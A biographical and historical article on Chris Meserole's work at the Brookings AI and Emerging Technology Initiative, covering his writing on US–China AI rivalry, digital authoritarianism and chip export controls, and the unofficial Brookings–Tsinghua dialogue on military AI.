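# Chris Meserole and the Brookings Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative, 2019–2023

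## The Brookings AI initiative and Meserole's part in it

Chris Meserole is a political scientist who works on the security risks of artificial intelligence. In October 2023 he became the first executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded that July to work on the safety of the most capable AI models. Before that he spent eight years at the Brookings Institution, a large non-partisan think tank in Washington, where he helped run and later directed the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative (the Initiative).

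Between 2018 and 2023, most of today's institutions for governing AI did not yet exist. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and governments held their first summit on AI safety, in Britain, a year later. Until then, much of the thinking about how AI might affect surveillance, war and US-China relations took place in think tanks and universities. Meserole wrote about all three subjects and helped found an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held since October 2019.

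### Washington in 2018

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. The next year the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and people in Washington began to talk of an arms race. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, in remarks that CNAS (2020) published, recalled that not long before, anyone who talked about AI in Washington sounded as if they had watched too many science fiction films. Within a few years the White House, Congress and the agencies had all taken it up. At Brookings, West and Allen (2018) wrote in *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world*, published that April, that the change had already reached "every walk of life". President Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI on 11 February 2019. HFES's *Snapshot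 Federal Conversations in Artificial Intelligence*, a digest from a professional society for human factors and ergonomics, lists the order first in its account of White House activity. Much of the talk was about who was ahead. Center for Data Innovation's *Who Is Winning the AI Race* scored China, the European Union and the United States on talent, research, development, adoption, data and hardware, and put the United States first. Meserole took up two subjects that such a scorecard leaves out, accidents and what a government might do with the technology to its own citizens.

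The debate borrowed terms from older arguments about arms and trade. A *security dilemma* arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe and respond in kind, leaving both less secure even if neither wants a war. Suppose one navy buys software that finds submarines, to protect its own coast. The other navy keeps its nuclear deterrent on submarines and cannot be sure the software will be used only near that coast, so it builds more submarines. The first navy sees the fleet growing and buys more software.

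AI makes this kind of guessing harder because it is a *dual-use technology*, with both civilian and military uses. A system that finds tumours in scans and one that finds tanks in satellite pictures may share most of their design and run on the same chips. An outsider who counts a rival's data centres therefore learns little about what they are used for.

*Export controls* are legal limits on selling particular goods, software or know-how to particular countries or buyers. They are imprecise when applied to a dual-use technology. A ban that keeps a chip from a rival's army will probably also keep it from the rival's hospitals. The rival may also see the ban as a hostile act, which recreates the security dilemma in another form.

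A *track-two dialogue* consists of unofficial talks between experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. Official talks are called track one. Because track-two participants do not represent their governments, they can suggest an idea and later drop it without diplomatic consequences, but they cannot commit a government to anything. Their work affects policy only if someone takes it to people in office who listen.

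### An initiative for the whole of Brookings

A scholar of foreign policy led the Initiative, but it did not belong to Brookings's Foreign Policy programme or to any of the other four research programmes (Economic Studies, Global Economy and Development, Governance Studies and Metropolitan Policy). Brookings (2025) describes it as "institution-wide", with subjects that range from the future of work to the global governance of technology and a shifting geopolitical landscape.

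The Initiative began with John R. Allen, a retired Marine general who became president of Brookings in 2017. According to Brookings' *2019 Annual Report* (2019), Allen chose three Presidential Research Priorities, broad enough to draw on scholars from every programme, and launched them in 2018. They were AI and emerging technology, the future of the middle class, and American leadership. Brookings pursued the first through the Initiative, whose stated purpose was to advance sound public policy on AI at the global, national and local levels and to narrow the gaps between industry, civil society and policymakers.

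Brookings correctly gives 2018 as the founding year, but the Initiative at that point looks more like a common heading for existing work than an office with a staff. Starting that September, scholars from across Brookings produced a series of papers, *A Blueprint for the Future of AI* (2018), on how AI was affecting their own fields. The papers covered cities, access to credit, energy, trade, national security, the algorithms that assign children to schools, and the uneven effects of automation on different parts of the country. In its 2019 annual report, Brookings still described the Initiative's workstreams as future work. The structure with named leaders dates from about 2019, when Meserole became deputy director.

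The Initiative had three workstreams. Darrell West, the head of Governance Studies, led the work on AI governance. Nicol Turner Lee, also of Governance Studies, led the work on AI and bias, and Meserole led the work on AI and national security. The Initiative also absorbed a project on democracies and emerging technology under Alina Polyakova, a Foreign Policy fellow and Meserole's frequent co-author.

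Brookings' *2020 Annual Report* (2020) gives an idea of what each of them did with the first year:

- **Governance.** West's group published on facial recognition, health insurance and liability law, and held a roundtable with Lynne Parker of the White House science office.
- **Bias.** Turner Lee's group worked on hiring algorithms and fairness in automated decisions. One of its scholars, Makada Henry-Nickie, testified to a House of Representatives task force on AI, and others briefed the Department of Homeland Security.
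- **National security.** Meserole's workstream produced an edited volume, *The Global Race for Technological Superiority*, with the Italian Institute for International Political Studies. It also produced a series of papers on Chinese AI with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Brookings added in its annual report that the papers on China had "already helped frame the policy conversation". The report, written partly for donors, includes no evidence for this claim.

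In August 2020 Turner Lee chaired a webinar on a book about AI by Allen and West, transcribed in Brookings' *Why the World Is at a Turning Point with Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Even Allen, a general, talked first about pandemics and then about climate change when asked why he had written the book. West listed its case studies as health care, education, transport, e-commerce and national defence. Security was one of several subjects for Brookings' leaders, and Meserole's workstream made up a similar share of the Initiative.

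Brookings had moved somewhat towards Meserole's interests by the end of 2020. In that year's report it described the defining challenge for democracies as governing AI responsibly and in a way that counters its "growing use by illiberal regimes", and promised that the Initiative would work on this challenge. This is close to what Meserole and Polyakova had been writing about since 2018.

The presidential priorities influenced the research programmes' work but did "not dictate" it, so whoever ran the Initiative had to persuade scholars who answered to somebody else. By July 2024, according to the Brookings job advertisement *Senior Fellow and Director, Artificial Intelligence & Emerging Technology Initiative*, the director was to spend 80 per cent of the job on the Initiative, reporting to the president of Brookings, and 20 per cent on their own research, under the head of whichever programme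 best suited it. If the arrangement was similar in Meserole's time, it explains how he could hold a fellowship in Foreign Policy and an institution-wide post at once.

### Money and leadership

Allen paid for the presidential priorities by raising flexible gifts for the President's Special Initiatives Fund, and scholars submitted proposals to compete for the money. Brookings reported that in the 2020 financial year the fund supported AI work by Sanjay Patnaik, the new director of the Center on Regulation and Markets, and Joshua Meltzer, a trade specialist. Brookings named no donor to the Initiative in its accounts of it in the 2019 and 2020 reports. A Ford Foundation grant in the 2019 report went not to the Initiative but to the Foreign Policy programme's large study of China's global reach, which had AI among its topics.

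Unfortunately, those accounts don't show whether the companies behind the Frontier Model Forum, where Meserole went next, had earlier helped pay for the Initiative. Pooled funding also makes this hard to determine in principle, because a gift to the pool isn't tied to a single project.

The record on leadership is also incomplete. Meserole was deputy director from 2019, which implies there was a director, but Brookings didn't name one in either annual report. Allen may have filled the role without the title, since the Initiative was his priority and he controlled its main fund, but this is a guess. Jessica Brandt, another fellow in Foreign Policy, was the Initiative's policy director at some point, according to her Brookings staff page, *Jessica Brandt*, which gives no dates for the post.

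### Meserole's posts

Three versions of Meserole's curriculum vitae on the Brookings website, dated in their file names, show how his title changed. Those of 2 January 2020 (Meserole, 2020) and 27 April 2020 (Meserole, 2020) list him as deputy director from 2019. The version of 19 January 2021 (Meserole, 2021) lists a new post, director of research and policy, starting in 2020. He therefore took up the new post between late April and the end of 2020.

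| Years | Post at Brookings |
|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | Pre-doctoral fellow, Foreign Policy |
| 2016–2017 | Post-doctoral fellow, Foreign Policy |
| From 2017 | Fellow, Foreign Policy |
| 2019–2020 | Deputy director of the Initiative |
| From 2020 | Director of research and policy of the Initiative |
| Start unknown (after January 2021) | Director of the Initiative |

The only real uncertainty is when Meserole became director. Brookings' *Chris Meserole*, his page as a former expert there, and Lawfare's *Chris Meserole*, a contributor's note on a website about national security law, both give the title without a date. The sources show only that he became director after 19 January 2021 and before he left for the Frontier Model Forum in October 2023. He was a junior fellow when Allen launched the Initiative, ran one of its three workstreams in its early years, and became director only later,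 for at most his last two years and nine months at Brookings.

### Training

Meserole took an unusual route to AI. He graduated from Harvard in 2002, earned two divinity degrees at Yale in 2009 and 2010, and finished a doctorate at the University of Maryland in 2017, where his fields were comparative politics and political methodology, which covers statistics and research design. In April 2020 he listed his methods as Bayesian inference, network analysis, hierarchical models, and programming in R and Python with standard machine-learning software, all of which working data scientists use. So he could build the kind of models he wrote about. One of his early Brookings pieces was a primer on machine learning.

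*Interpretable machine learning* is the method on the list that matters most for what came later. It is the attempt to build or analyse models so that a person can see why they gave a particular answer. A model that screens loan applications can be right on average and still base a refusal on something absurd, and its accuracy score will not reveal this. People who have worked on that problem tend to ask how a system fails and whether anyone would notice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Meet Chris Meserole* mentions this background, and adds that he focused on AI safety and on testing and evaluation in the US–China dialogue. That focus fits his background well, though it does not follow from it.

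His other specialism was extremism. In 2019 he and Daniel Byman, a terrorism scholar at Brookings, wrote about how technology companies should deal with terrorist content. That year he also joined the advisory network of the Christchurch Call, a pledge to remove such content that governments and companies made after the attacks on two mosques in New Zealand. From 2020 he helped to lead a working group on recommendation algorithms and violent extremism for the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which large technology companies had founded. This work gave him practice at getting rival firms and their critics to work on a shared safety problem, which later became his job.

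Meserole's work on extremism also led him to study surveillance. A biography from his years as deputy director, published by the RESOLVE Network, a group of researchers on violent extremism, lists among his subjects the use of AI by authoritarian governments, often "under the pretext of 'countering extremism'". A state that wants to watch a religious minority can call it a terrorist threat and then buy much the same tools that a democracy would buy to find actual terrorists. In July 2020 Meserole, whose background included divinity school, terrorism research and machine learning, testified to the US Commission on International Religious Freedom on the surveillance of religion in China.

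## Writing on AI rivalry and digital surveillance, 2018–2023

Most writing on AI and national security in 2018 dealt with autonomous weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, an essay for Lawfare, Meserole (2018) asked how AI would affect the security dilemma between the United States and China, and whether it could help push them into a war neither wanted.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

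Meserole argued that new military technologies have always made security dilemmas worse because each side is unsure how its rival will use them and how powerful they will become. AI creates both kinds of uncertainty at once. In the 1930s every major power knew roughly what aircraft, radar and mechanised artillery could do, but nobody knew how an army would use them in battle until Germany overran Poland and France. Early in the Cold War, Washington and Moscow each worried that the other would develop more powerful nuclear missiles, which led to an arms race.

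It is uncertain how militaries will use AI because they build it into tanks, aircraft, submarines, command centres and supply systems rather than fielding it as a separate weapon. Nobody could say what a swarm of unmanned submarines would do to naval warfare, or which military would fit AI into its tactics best. Meserole argued that even without those answers, the chance that a rival might find a clever use first is enough to alarm a strategist.

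Meserole traced doubts about power to the pace of progress in AI, which he treated as the product of algorithms, data and computing power. Each had been improving at a fairly regular exponential rate, so short-run forecasts could be good, but a breakthrough could upset longer-run ones. The possible breakthroughs he singled out were algorithms that learn from very few examples; neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate the brain's; and quantum computers, which might search the huge range of moves open to a drone swarm far faster than an ordinary machine. A rival that made such a breakthrough first might gain a lead nobody could close, so a cautious government would start arming against that possibility immediately.

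Meserole thought the doubts about use were easier to reduce. Militaries can run war games to think up new tactics, and they can demonstrate their own in public, as China's navy had done with a fleet of more than 50 drones. This is the weakest part of the essay, because uncertainty causes only some of the fear in a security dilemma. The other side learns from a demonstration what a navy can do, but if that is frightening, it will probably respond.

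### Free trade in applications, limits on hardware

Doubts about future power were harder to deal with, because private companies with a global supply chain were doing most of the development. Meserole gave the two governments three options:

- Full cooperation, with open trade in commercial AI and joint bodies to monitor its military uses.
- Full competition, with strict export controls on AI hardware and software and a bigger effort at home.
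- A mixture, with controls on selected hardware and software and bilateral channels for sharing information about the technologies under control.

He ruled out full cooperation because neither government trusted the other enough to depend on its technology. He also argued against full competition, since neither country could afford to split the supply chain and separation would make it harder for each to judge what the other could build. Each country can learn a good deal about the other's abilities from the AI products on the market, and would learn much less if the two industries were sealed off from each other.

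That left the mixture, which he called the "least worst option". He feared that it would prove "too clever by half" if governments chose the controls ad hoc, so he suggested basing them on the distinction between using AI and producing it. The two countries would trade AI applications fairly freely but put strict limits on the hardware needed to make them, such as neuromorphic chips and quantum computers.

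The free-trade half of Meserole's compromise had a problem from the start, because China already blocked Google, Facebook and Twitter. The hardware limits would in practice fall mostly on China, which had far less advanced hardware to withhold, although Meserole wrote as though both countries would impose controls. A Chinese strategist could reasonably have read the compromise as a milder form of full competition.

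### The arms race label

Meserole ended the essay by describing a limited AI arms race as "far preferable to an all-out one". In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) argued that the competition should not be called an arms race. He used a definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, under which an arms race requires abnormally fast growth in military spending by two or more rivals, driven by their rivalry. Spending normally grows by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 per cent and can reach 25. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 financial year, about 0.7 per cent of its budget.

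Scharre admitted that nobody can count AI systems as they count ships, and that most investment in AI takes place in private companies. He replied that little of the private money goes into weapons. But AI is dual-use, so an army can draw on commercial work later, and a test based on defence budgets would miss that.

Scharre's better reason for advising governments to stop talking about an AI arms race is practical. A government that believes it is in a race may cut corners on testing. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, and in April 2000 that hazard caused a crash that killed 19 people.

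Scharre preferred to call the competition a "security dilemma", so he and Meserole agreed on the main point. But he also described two dangers that Meserole had left out in 2018. One is that militaries will use badly tested systems too soon. The other is that each side will automate more decisions to keep up with the other, until a battle moves too fast for commanders to control or stop. Stock markets have had "flash crashes" of this kind, and regulators now halt trading when prices move too quickly, but no regulator has authority over rival armies. The two governments can discuss both dangers even if neither will reveal what its weapons can do. Scharre noted that track-two dialogues on these risks had already begun. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, Meserole's own practical response to his 2018 concern, was then in its second year.

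### Exporting digital authoritarianism

In the 2019 Brookings policy brief *Exporting digital authoritarianism*, Polyakova and Meserole used "digital authoritarianism" to mean authoritarian governments' use of digital technology to surveil, repress and manipulate people at home and abroad. They argued that China and Russia had each developed their own model and begun to export it.

The Chinese model is expensive and technical. The state took legal control of the internet in 1996, when only 150,000 Chinese people were online, and by 2019 more than sixty agencies were policing it. From 2005 the police added a national network of cameras, and AI companies such as SenseTime were developing software to pick out and follow individuals across it. The most extreme version was in Xinjiang, where police scanned irises and took DNA at checkpoints, the authorities could force Uighurs to install spyware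 on their phones, and every vehicle had to carry a satellite navigation system. Polyakova and Meserole described the national "social credit" score, which would combine people's bank, hospital and online records, as still mostly an aspiration.

Russia had let its internet develop fairly freely and lacked China's money, so it relied more on law and intimidation. Russian providers must install equipment called SORM, which sends a copy of all traffic to the security service. Attempts at technical blocking went badly. When the government tried to block the messaging app Telegram in 2018, it blocked at least 18 million internet addresses and disrupted banks and transport, but Telegram kept working. Russia's main export was disinformation, although most former Soviet states had also copied parts of its surveillance system. Polyakova and Meserole thought the Russian model might spread further in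 the long run because more governments could afford it.

Later research gives that prediction some support. Andrzejewski, Horigoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Innovators and Emulators*, studied censorship in Azerbaijan, Nicaragua, Serbia, Turkey and Uganda. They found that some governments had copied Chinese or Russian laws almost word for word. Nicaragua had little technical ability to censor, so it took a law from Russia and jailed journalists. The study covers only five countries, chosen to differ in region and in how far they had moved towards autocracy, so it can't show how common such copying is.

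In the brief, Polyakova and Meserole write that at least 18 countries used Chinese surveillance systems, a figure they took from a 2018 report by Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom. Sheena Chestnut Greitens, a political scientist at the University of Texas, found that China had exported surveillance platforms for policing to more than 80 countries by late 2019, according to the Asia Policy Program's *Sheena Greitens Contributes to Wilson Center Report on The Rise of China* (2021). The two figures may rest on different definitions, but the gap is so large that Freedom House probably missed much of the trade.

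Polyakova and Meserole made five recommendations:

- Tighten export controls, especially on the advanced processors and sensors that China still bought from the West for some of its surveillance systems.
- Label governments "digital authoritarian" if they routinely use mass surveillance without safeguards, and put heavy sanctions on companies that supply them, including American and European ones.
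- Develop a democratic model of digital governance, including surveillance that protects civil liberties, that can compete with the authoritarian ones.
- Agree a code of conduct among democratic governments, technology companies and civil society.
- Pay for public education about information manipulation.

A government could have started on the first two immediately. By their own account, the third matters most, because they expected the Chinese model to keep spreading unless democracies offered a product as cheap and as good. But they didn't say what it would look like, who would build it or who would pay for it.

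### The 2020 testimony

On 22 July 2020 Meserole presented the argument to the US Commission on International Religious Freedom, a federal body that monitors religious persecution abroad. He repeated much of the earlier material on Xinjiang and described how surveillance reaches into private religious life, which authoritarian states had always found hard to police.

Meserole divided the digital surveillance of religion into four parts. Cameras inside mosques and churches let officials punish individual worshippers without closing the building, and location data can reveal when an underground congregation meets. Software from companies such as CloudWalk predicts from a person's face or clothing whether they belong to a religious minority, and alerts the police. Feeds from phones and smart televisions can expose religious practice inside a home. Logging software on phones exposes people's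 beliefs, and officials had detained people merely for texting verses of the Quran.

Meserole told the commission that the face-classifying software was probably not very accurate and that the police used it anyway. In a hypothetical case where one passer-by in a thousand is Uighur and the software is right 95 per cent of the time, it would produce about fifty false alerts for every true one. The law gave people little protection against such mistakes. Xinjiang's rules on "extremism" were so vague, he said, that officials with enough data on someone could usually find something in it to justify detention.

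He again made five requests. He asked the United States to press Saudi Arabia and other Muslim countries to speak out, seek access to the camps for independent monitors, and consider making its participation in the 2022 Beijing Olympics conditional on an end to mass repression. He also wanted it to develop international standards for responsible AI and follow them in its own counter-terrorism work. Finally, he wanted it to join the Netherlands and Japan in blocking sales to China of photolithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon.

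### Who drives the demand?

Jessica Chen Weiss, then a political scientist at Cornell, thought this line of argument gave China too much credit. In *Understanding and Rolling Back Digital Authoritarianism* (2020), she argued that demand for surveillance technology, and what governments do with it, depend more on local politics than on Chinese strategy. Saudi Arabia buys from Huawei, but also from American, British and Japanese companies. Polyakova and Meserole had used Ecuador, whose cameras sent footage to its intelligence services, as a warning. Weiss pointed out that a new government had since opened an investigation and shown its records to the *New York Times*, whose reporting Polyakova and Meserole had cited.

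She also asked what would have happened without the technology. A government that buys Chinese cameras may have been about to crack down anyway, using informers and police force if necessary. Polyakova and Meserole's examples can't show whether that was the case, because they come only from countries that bought the systems.

In *Dealing with demand for China's global surveillance exports*, published by Brookings in 2020, Greitens reported that countries were more likely to adopt Chinese surveillance systems if they were strategically important to China or had high crime rates. How democratic a country was made little difference.

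In a written exchange among Brookings scholars that Hass, Kim and colleagues (2021) organised, Meserole softened his earlier position. Citing Greitens, he said that the fear of China exporting its model of government was to some extent "misplaced". He now saw the danger as a loss of leverage, since a Western government can insist on rules for surveillance technology when its own companies supply it, but not when the buyer goes to Huawei. This claim is more modest than the one in the brief and easier to defend.

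Better data, published later, supports the brief more than Meserole's concession might suggest. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected 1,636 deals in surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, including 250 export deals by China and 215 by the United States. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to buy from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. American exports showed no such pattern. The raw difference is modest, with an average of 2.2 Chinese deals for each autocracy or weak democracy and 1.6 for each mature democracy, which may be why Greitens saw little correlation. The finding about unrest partly supports Weiss, since it means that domestic trouble prompts governments to buy surveillance AI.

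Carter and Carter's *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025) came closest to answering Weiss's question about what would have happened otherwise. They named the 2019 brief among the works behind a consensus that had almost no quantitative evidence, and tested that consensus on 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They used data from countries without Huawei projects to estimate how each recipient country would have developed without one. In autocracies, Huawei's technology led to more digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, filtering and targeted repression. They found no effect on any of these in democracies. They also did not find that the type of government determined which countries got projects. That seemed to depend on market size, demand for cheap equipment and earlier Chinese aid.

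Weiss was largely right about why governments buy the equipment, but Polyakova and Meserole were right to worry about how autocracies use it. Carter and Carter also found no link between repression and the growth of digital infrastructure in general, which gives some support to policies aimed specifically at Chinese suppliers. But their data cover only one company and end in 2017, before most of the AI systems in the brief were widely used.

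China has since moved beyond selling equipment. Greitens, who co-wrote the Strauss Center's *China's Authoritarian Exports* (2025), reported with colleagues in June 2026 that China had signed at least 205 police and security agreements with more than seventy-four countries since 2006.

### Less on China after 2020

Meserole seems to have published little on US–China rivalry between 2021 and 2023. The main item is the December 2021 exchange, which belonged to the Foreign Policy programme's project on China, not to the Initiative. The contributors' notes list him as director of research, so he had probably not yet become the Initiative's director.

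He also discussed Taiwan in the exchange. He expected China to respond to new American alliances by testing US resolve over the island, because neither Russia nor the countries in China's Belt and Road investment programme could offer China much technical help. The world economy's dependence on Taiwan's chip factories might protect the island, but it would also give China leverage over everyone else if China threatened to seize or destroy them. He proposed building more factories in the United States and allied countries. He also asked a colleague whether the country with better technology would know how to fight with it, a question he had raised in 2018.

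Other parts of Brookings continued to study surveillance exports. Meserole commented on drafts of *Geopolitical implications of AI and digital surveillance adoption*, a June 2022 paper from Brookings' Foreign Policy program. The Center on Regulation and Markets published the first version of the trade study by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023).

### The chip controls, predicted and actual

Meserole's choice of hardware in 2018 turned out to be wrong. Developers train the leading AI models on large numbers of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for video games, and neither neuromorphic chips nor quantum computers have displaced them. His essay mentioned GPUs only as the hardware then in use. His choices improved each time he returned to the subject, as he focused on advanced processors in 2019, photolithography machines in 2020 and Taiwan's factories in 2021.

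On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, chiefly Nvidia's GPUs, and of equipment for making advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan added their own limits on chipmaking equipment in 2023. These controls are close to what Meserole had asked for in his testimony, but he deserves little of the credit, since American officials had been pressing the Dutch to limit equipment sales since before he testified. The controls also fit his broader view that restrictions should target hardware. But he had imagined the two governments setting limits and sharing information about them, and the United States imposed the October 2022 rules against China on its own.

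His warning about ad hoc controls has held up better than his list of hardware. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit within the limits, in April 2025 and let them resume three months later. The administration then agreed to sales of a stronger chip, the H200. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), these chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff on them. No principle about using and producing AI leads to that result, because a tariff doesn't make a chip safer if it is too dangerous to sell to a rival.

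Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Kessler had also pressed his own staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The government issued new export rules on 16 November 2026. The next day Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping the chips to China. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) said this left the future of the licensing deal in doubt.

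## The unofficial US–China dialogue on military AI, 2019–2023

In his 2018 essay, Meserole said the United States and China should share information about the technologies they restricted, but the two governments had no regular talks on military AI. He helped found a track-two dialogue to fill that gap. Brookings ran the dialogue with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS).

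### How it began

At a webinar transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Meserole gave two reasons for starting the talks. One was the security dilemma he had described in 2018, which he thought was more dangerous because the two countries hardly communicated about AI. The other was that he thought it better to begin with the two leading developers of AI than with a global forum, because norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had started between two powers and then reached other countries.

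The nuclear comparison has some merit, since the United States and the Soviet Union worked out much of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves. It is weaker on verification, because inspectors can measure uranium but nobody has a comparable way to check what software an army is running.

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, gave the Chinese account of how the dialogue began at the same webinar. In July 2019 the World Peace Forum, a security conference that Tsinghua hosts in Beijing, held a session on AI. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, moderated it. Tom Stefanick of Brookings spoke at the session and, according to CISS, thought AI was unlikely to change most military systems in the foreseeable future. Afterwards Brookings approached Fu about a dialogue on AI and national security. (The automated transcript garbles the names, but Xiao can only have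 meant Fu.) The first meeting was in October.

People involved in the project credit different founders. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, named Fu and John Allen, then president of Brookings. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helped pay for the project, traced it to his own conversation with a "very senior leader" he didn't name. Ryan Hass, a China specialist at Brookings, called Meserole "one of the key drivers". These accounts are compatible. Allen, a retired four-star general, could bring Fu, a former Chinese vice minister, into talks much more easily than Meserole could as a junior fellow, but somebody then had to organise them. The Frontier Model Forum credits Meserole with doing so.

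### Sponsors and leaders

The money came from the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, Forrest's foundation in Australia. Gardels, who co-founded Berggruen, explained its interest in *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*. He thought conflict with China was unavoidable for the time being but cooperation on some dangers was urgent, so the two countries needed "a partnership of rivals". Forrest told the 2025 webinar that AI could make it possible to fight wars without harming civilians at all, a hope that went well beyond anything the experts agreed on.

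Fu and Allen chaired the dialogue for its first two and a half years, and Allen was still a chair at the sixth round in April 2022. He resigned from Brookings on 12 June, during a federal investigation into whether he had illegally lobbied for Qatar (Suderman and Mustian, 2022, *Brookings president resigns amid FBI probe on secret lobbying for Qatar*). The Justice Department closed the investigation early in 2023 without charging him.

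Colin Kahl, who was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy until July 2023, spoke at the eighth round that September. In January 2025 he said he had led the American delegation for "the past couple of years", so he probably took over in the summer of 2023. It is unclear who led it in the year or so after Allen left, but the most likely candidate is Hass, the American project lead since at least October 2021.

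On the Chinese side, Li Bin, a professor at Tsinghua, led the working team in 2020. By September 2021, Zhu Qichao of the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology had replaced him. CISS's interim report, *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), lists two retired senior colonels on the team and adds that "a few important team members" preferred to stay anonymous. Both institutions invited official observers and sent summaries to their governments, according to Xiao and Zhu. Although the talks were unofficial, these links to government gave the participants a better chance of being heard. Some participants' employers may also have made it hard for them to depart from official positions.

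| Round | Date | Place | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 October 2019 | Beijing | Small groups on separate issues |
| 2 | 14 February 2020 | Munich | Findings of those groups |
| 3 | 26–27 October 2020 | Online | Targets, human oversight, training data, norms |
| 4 | 20 April 2021 | Online | – |
| 5 | 30 October 2021 | Online | Key terms and five escalation scenarios |
| 6 | 7 April 2022 | Online | Lethal autonomous weapons and testing standards |
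| 7 | Between April 2022 and August 2023 | – | New working group on terms |
| 8 | 29 September 2023 | Milan | Terms, drone swarms and large language models |

CISS's later lists date the third round to 31 October 2020. That must be a mistake, because CISS (2020) had already published an account of the meeting on 30 October.

### Private talks and exchanged memos

The two teams agreed to keep their discussions and findings confidential, and did so for fourteen months, until December 2020. Meserole remembered this as "a few years". He thought privacy reduced the pressure on participants and helped them trust each other, as did dinners and side conversations. The teams had only two chances for these before the pandemic forced them online, and even at Munich some of the Chinese scholars had to join by video.

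Before each of the early rounds, the two sides also exchanged memos explaining how they understood particular topics. CISS's accounts from the time are consistent with this. *The Second Session of “China-US AI Security Dialogue” Held in Munich* (2020) reports that the teams exchanged research results before they met, and they did the same before the third round.

Meserole thought the most valuable memos were those on *failure modes*, the particular ways an AI system can go wrong. For example, an enemy might corrupt a targeting system's training data so that the system mistakes a bus for a tank. If each side believes the other doesn't know about such failures and won't guard against them, each has a reason to cut corners to avoid falling behind.

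A simple game with invented numbers illustrates the argument, which Meserole made only in words. Countries A and B each decide whether to test their military AI properly or rush it into service, and higher numbers are better.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B will test. If A tests, its expected payoff is 4*p*. If A rushes, its expected payoff is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Testing is better only if 4*p* is more than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be above two thirds.

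If A thinks the chance that B will test is one half, testing is worth 2 and rushing 2.5, so A rushes. B reasons the same way, and each ends up with 2 when both could have had 4 by testing. If B's memo then leads A to raise its estimate to 80 per cent, testing is worth 3.2 and rushing 2.8, so A tests, even though its goals are the same as before.

A lot depends on the value of 3 assigned to rushing while the rival tests. If it were 5, A would do better to rush whatever B did, and no memo could help. Someone who wants to deploy military AI quickly might argue that 5 is more accurate, because a lead in weapons is worth some accidents. The best reply is that a badly tested weapon also endangers the army that uses it.

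The game also leaves out whether A should believe the memo. B is better off when A tests, even if B plans to rush, so B would promise to be careful either way and A should discount the promise. A memo on failure modes is somewhat better evidence than a promise, because it is hard to describe how a technology fails without understanding it. But the memo shows only that its authors understand, and they were not the people who would decide how much testing a weapon gets.

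The Americans had little to check the Chinese memos against. Jacquelyn Schneider, a war-gaming specialist at Stanford's Hoover Institution who took part in the dialogue, said in 2025 that the United States had published its policies on military AI and that the American team was still waiting for something similar from China. Candour is also risky, because a frank memo could show a rival which weaknesses to attack.

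Meserole believed the memos had helped answer people who wanted to deploy military AI before it was ready. He may have been right, but he gave no example of a decision that changed because of the memos.

### The findings of December 2020

The teams broke their silence on 17 December 2020, when the Berggruen Institute's magazine *Noema* published a pair of essays by the two chairs. The next day they presented the findings at a Tsinghua forum, where Meserole was on the panel, as CISS (2020) reported. In Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, Allen set out the four topics the teams had discussed:

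- **Off-limits targets.** Do AI weapons need new limits on what they may attack, or zones where nobody may use them?
- **Proportionality and human oversight.** How can countries keep AI weapons from escalating a conflict by accident?
- **Off-limits data.** Should there be limits on the data used to train these weapons, or an agreement not to corrupt a rival's data?
- **International norms.** What part should the two countries play in writing rules for everyone else?

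The teams affirmed that AI weapons should comply with international law, especially the rules that armies must distinguish civilians from fighters and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. They also affirmed that these weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control" and that the two sides should keep talking. Allen stressed that these were the experts' views and not necessarily those of their governments.

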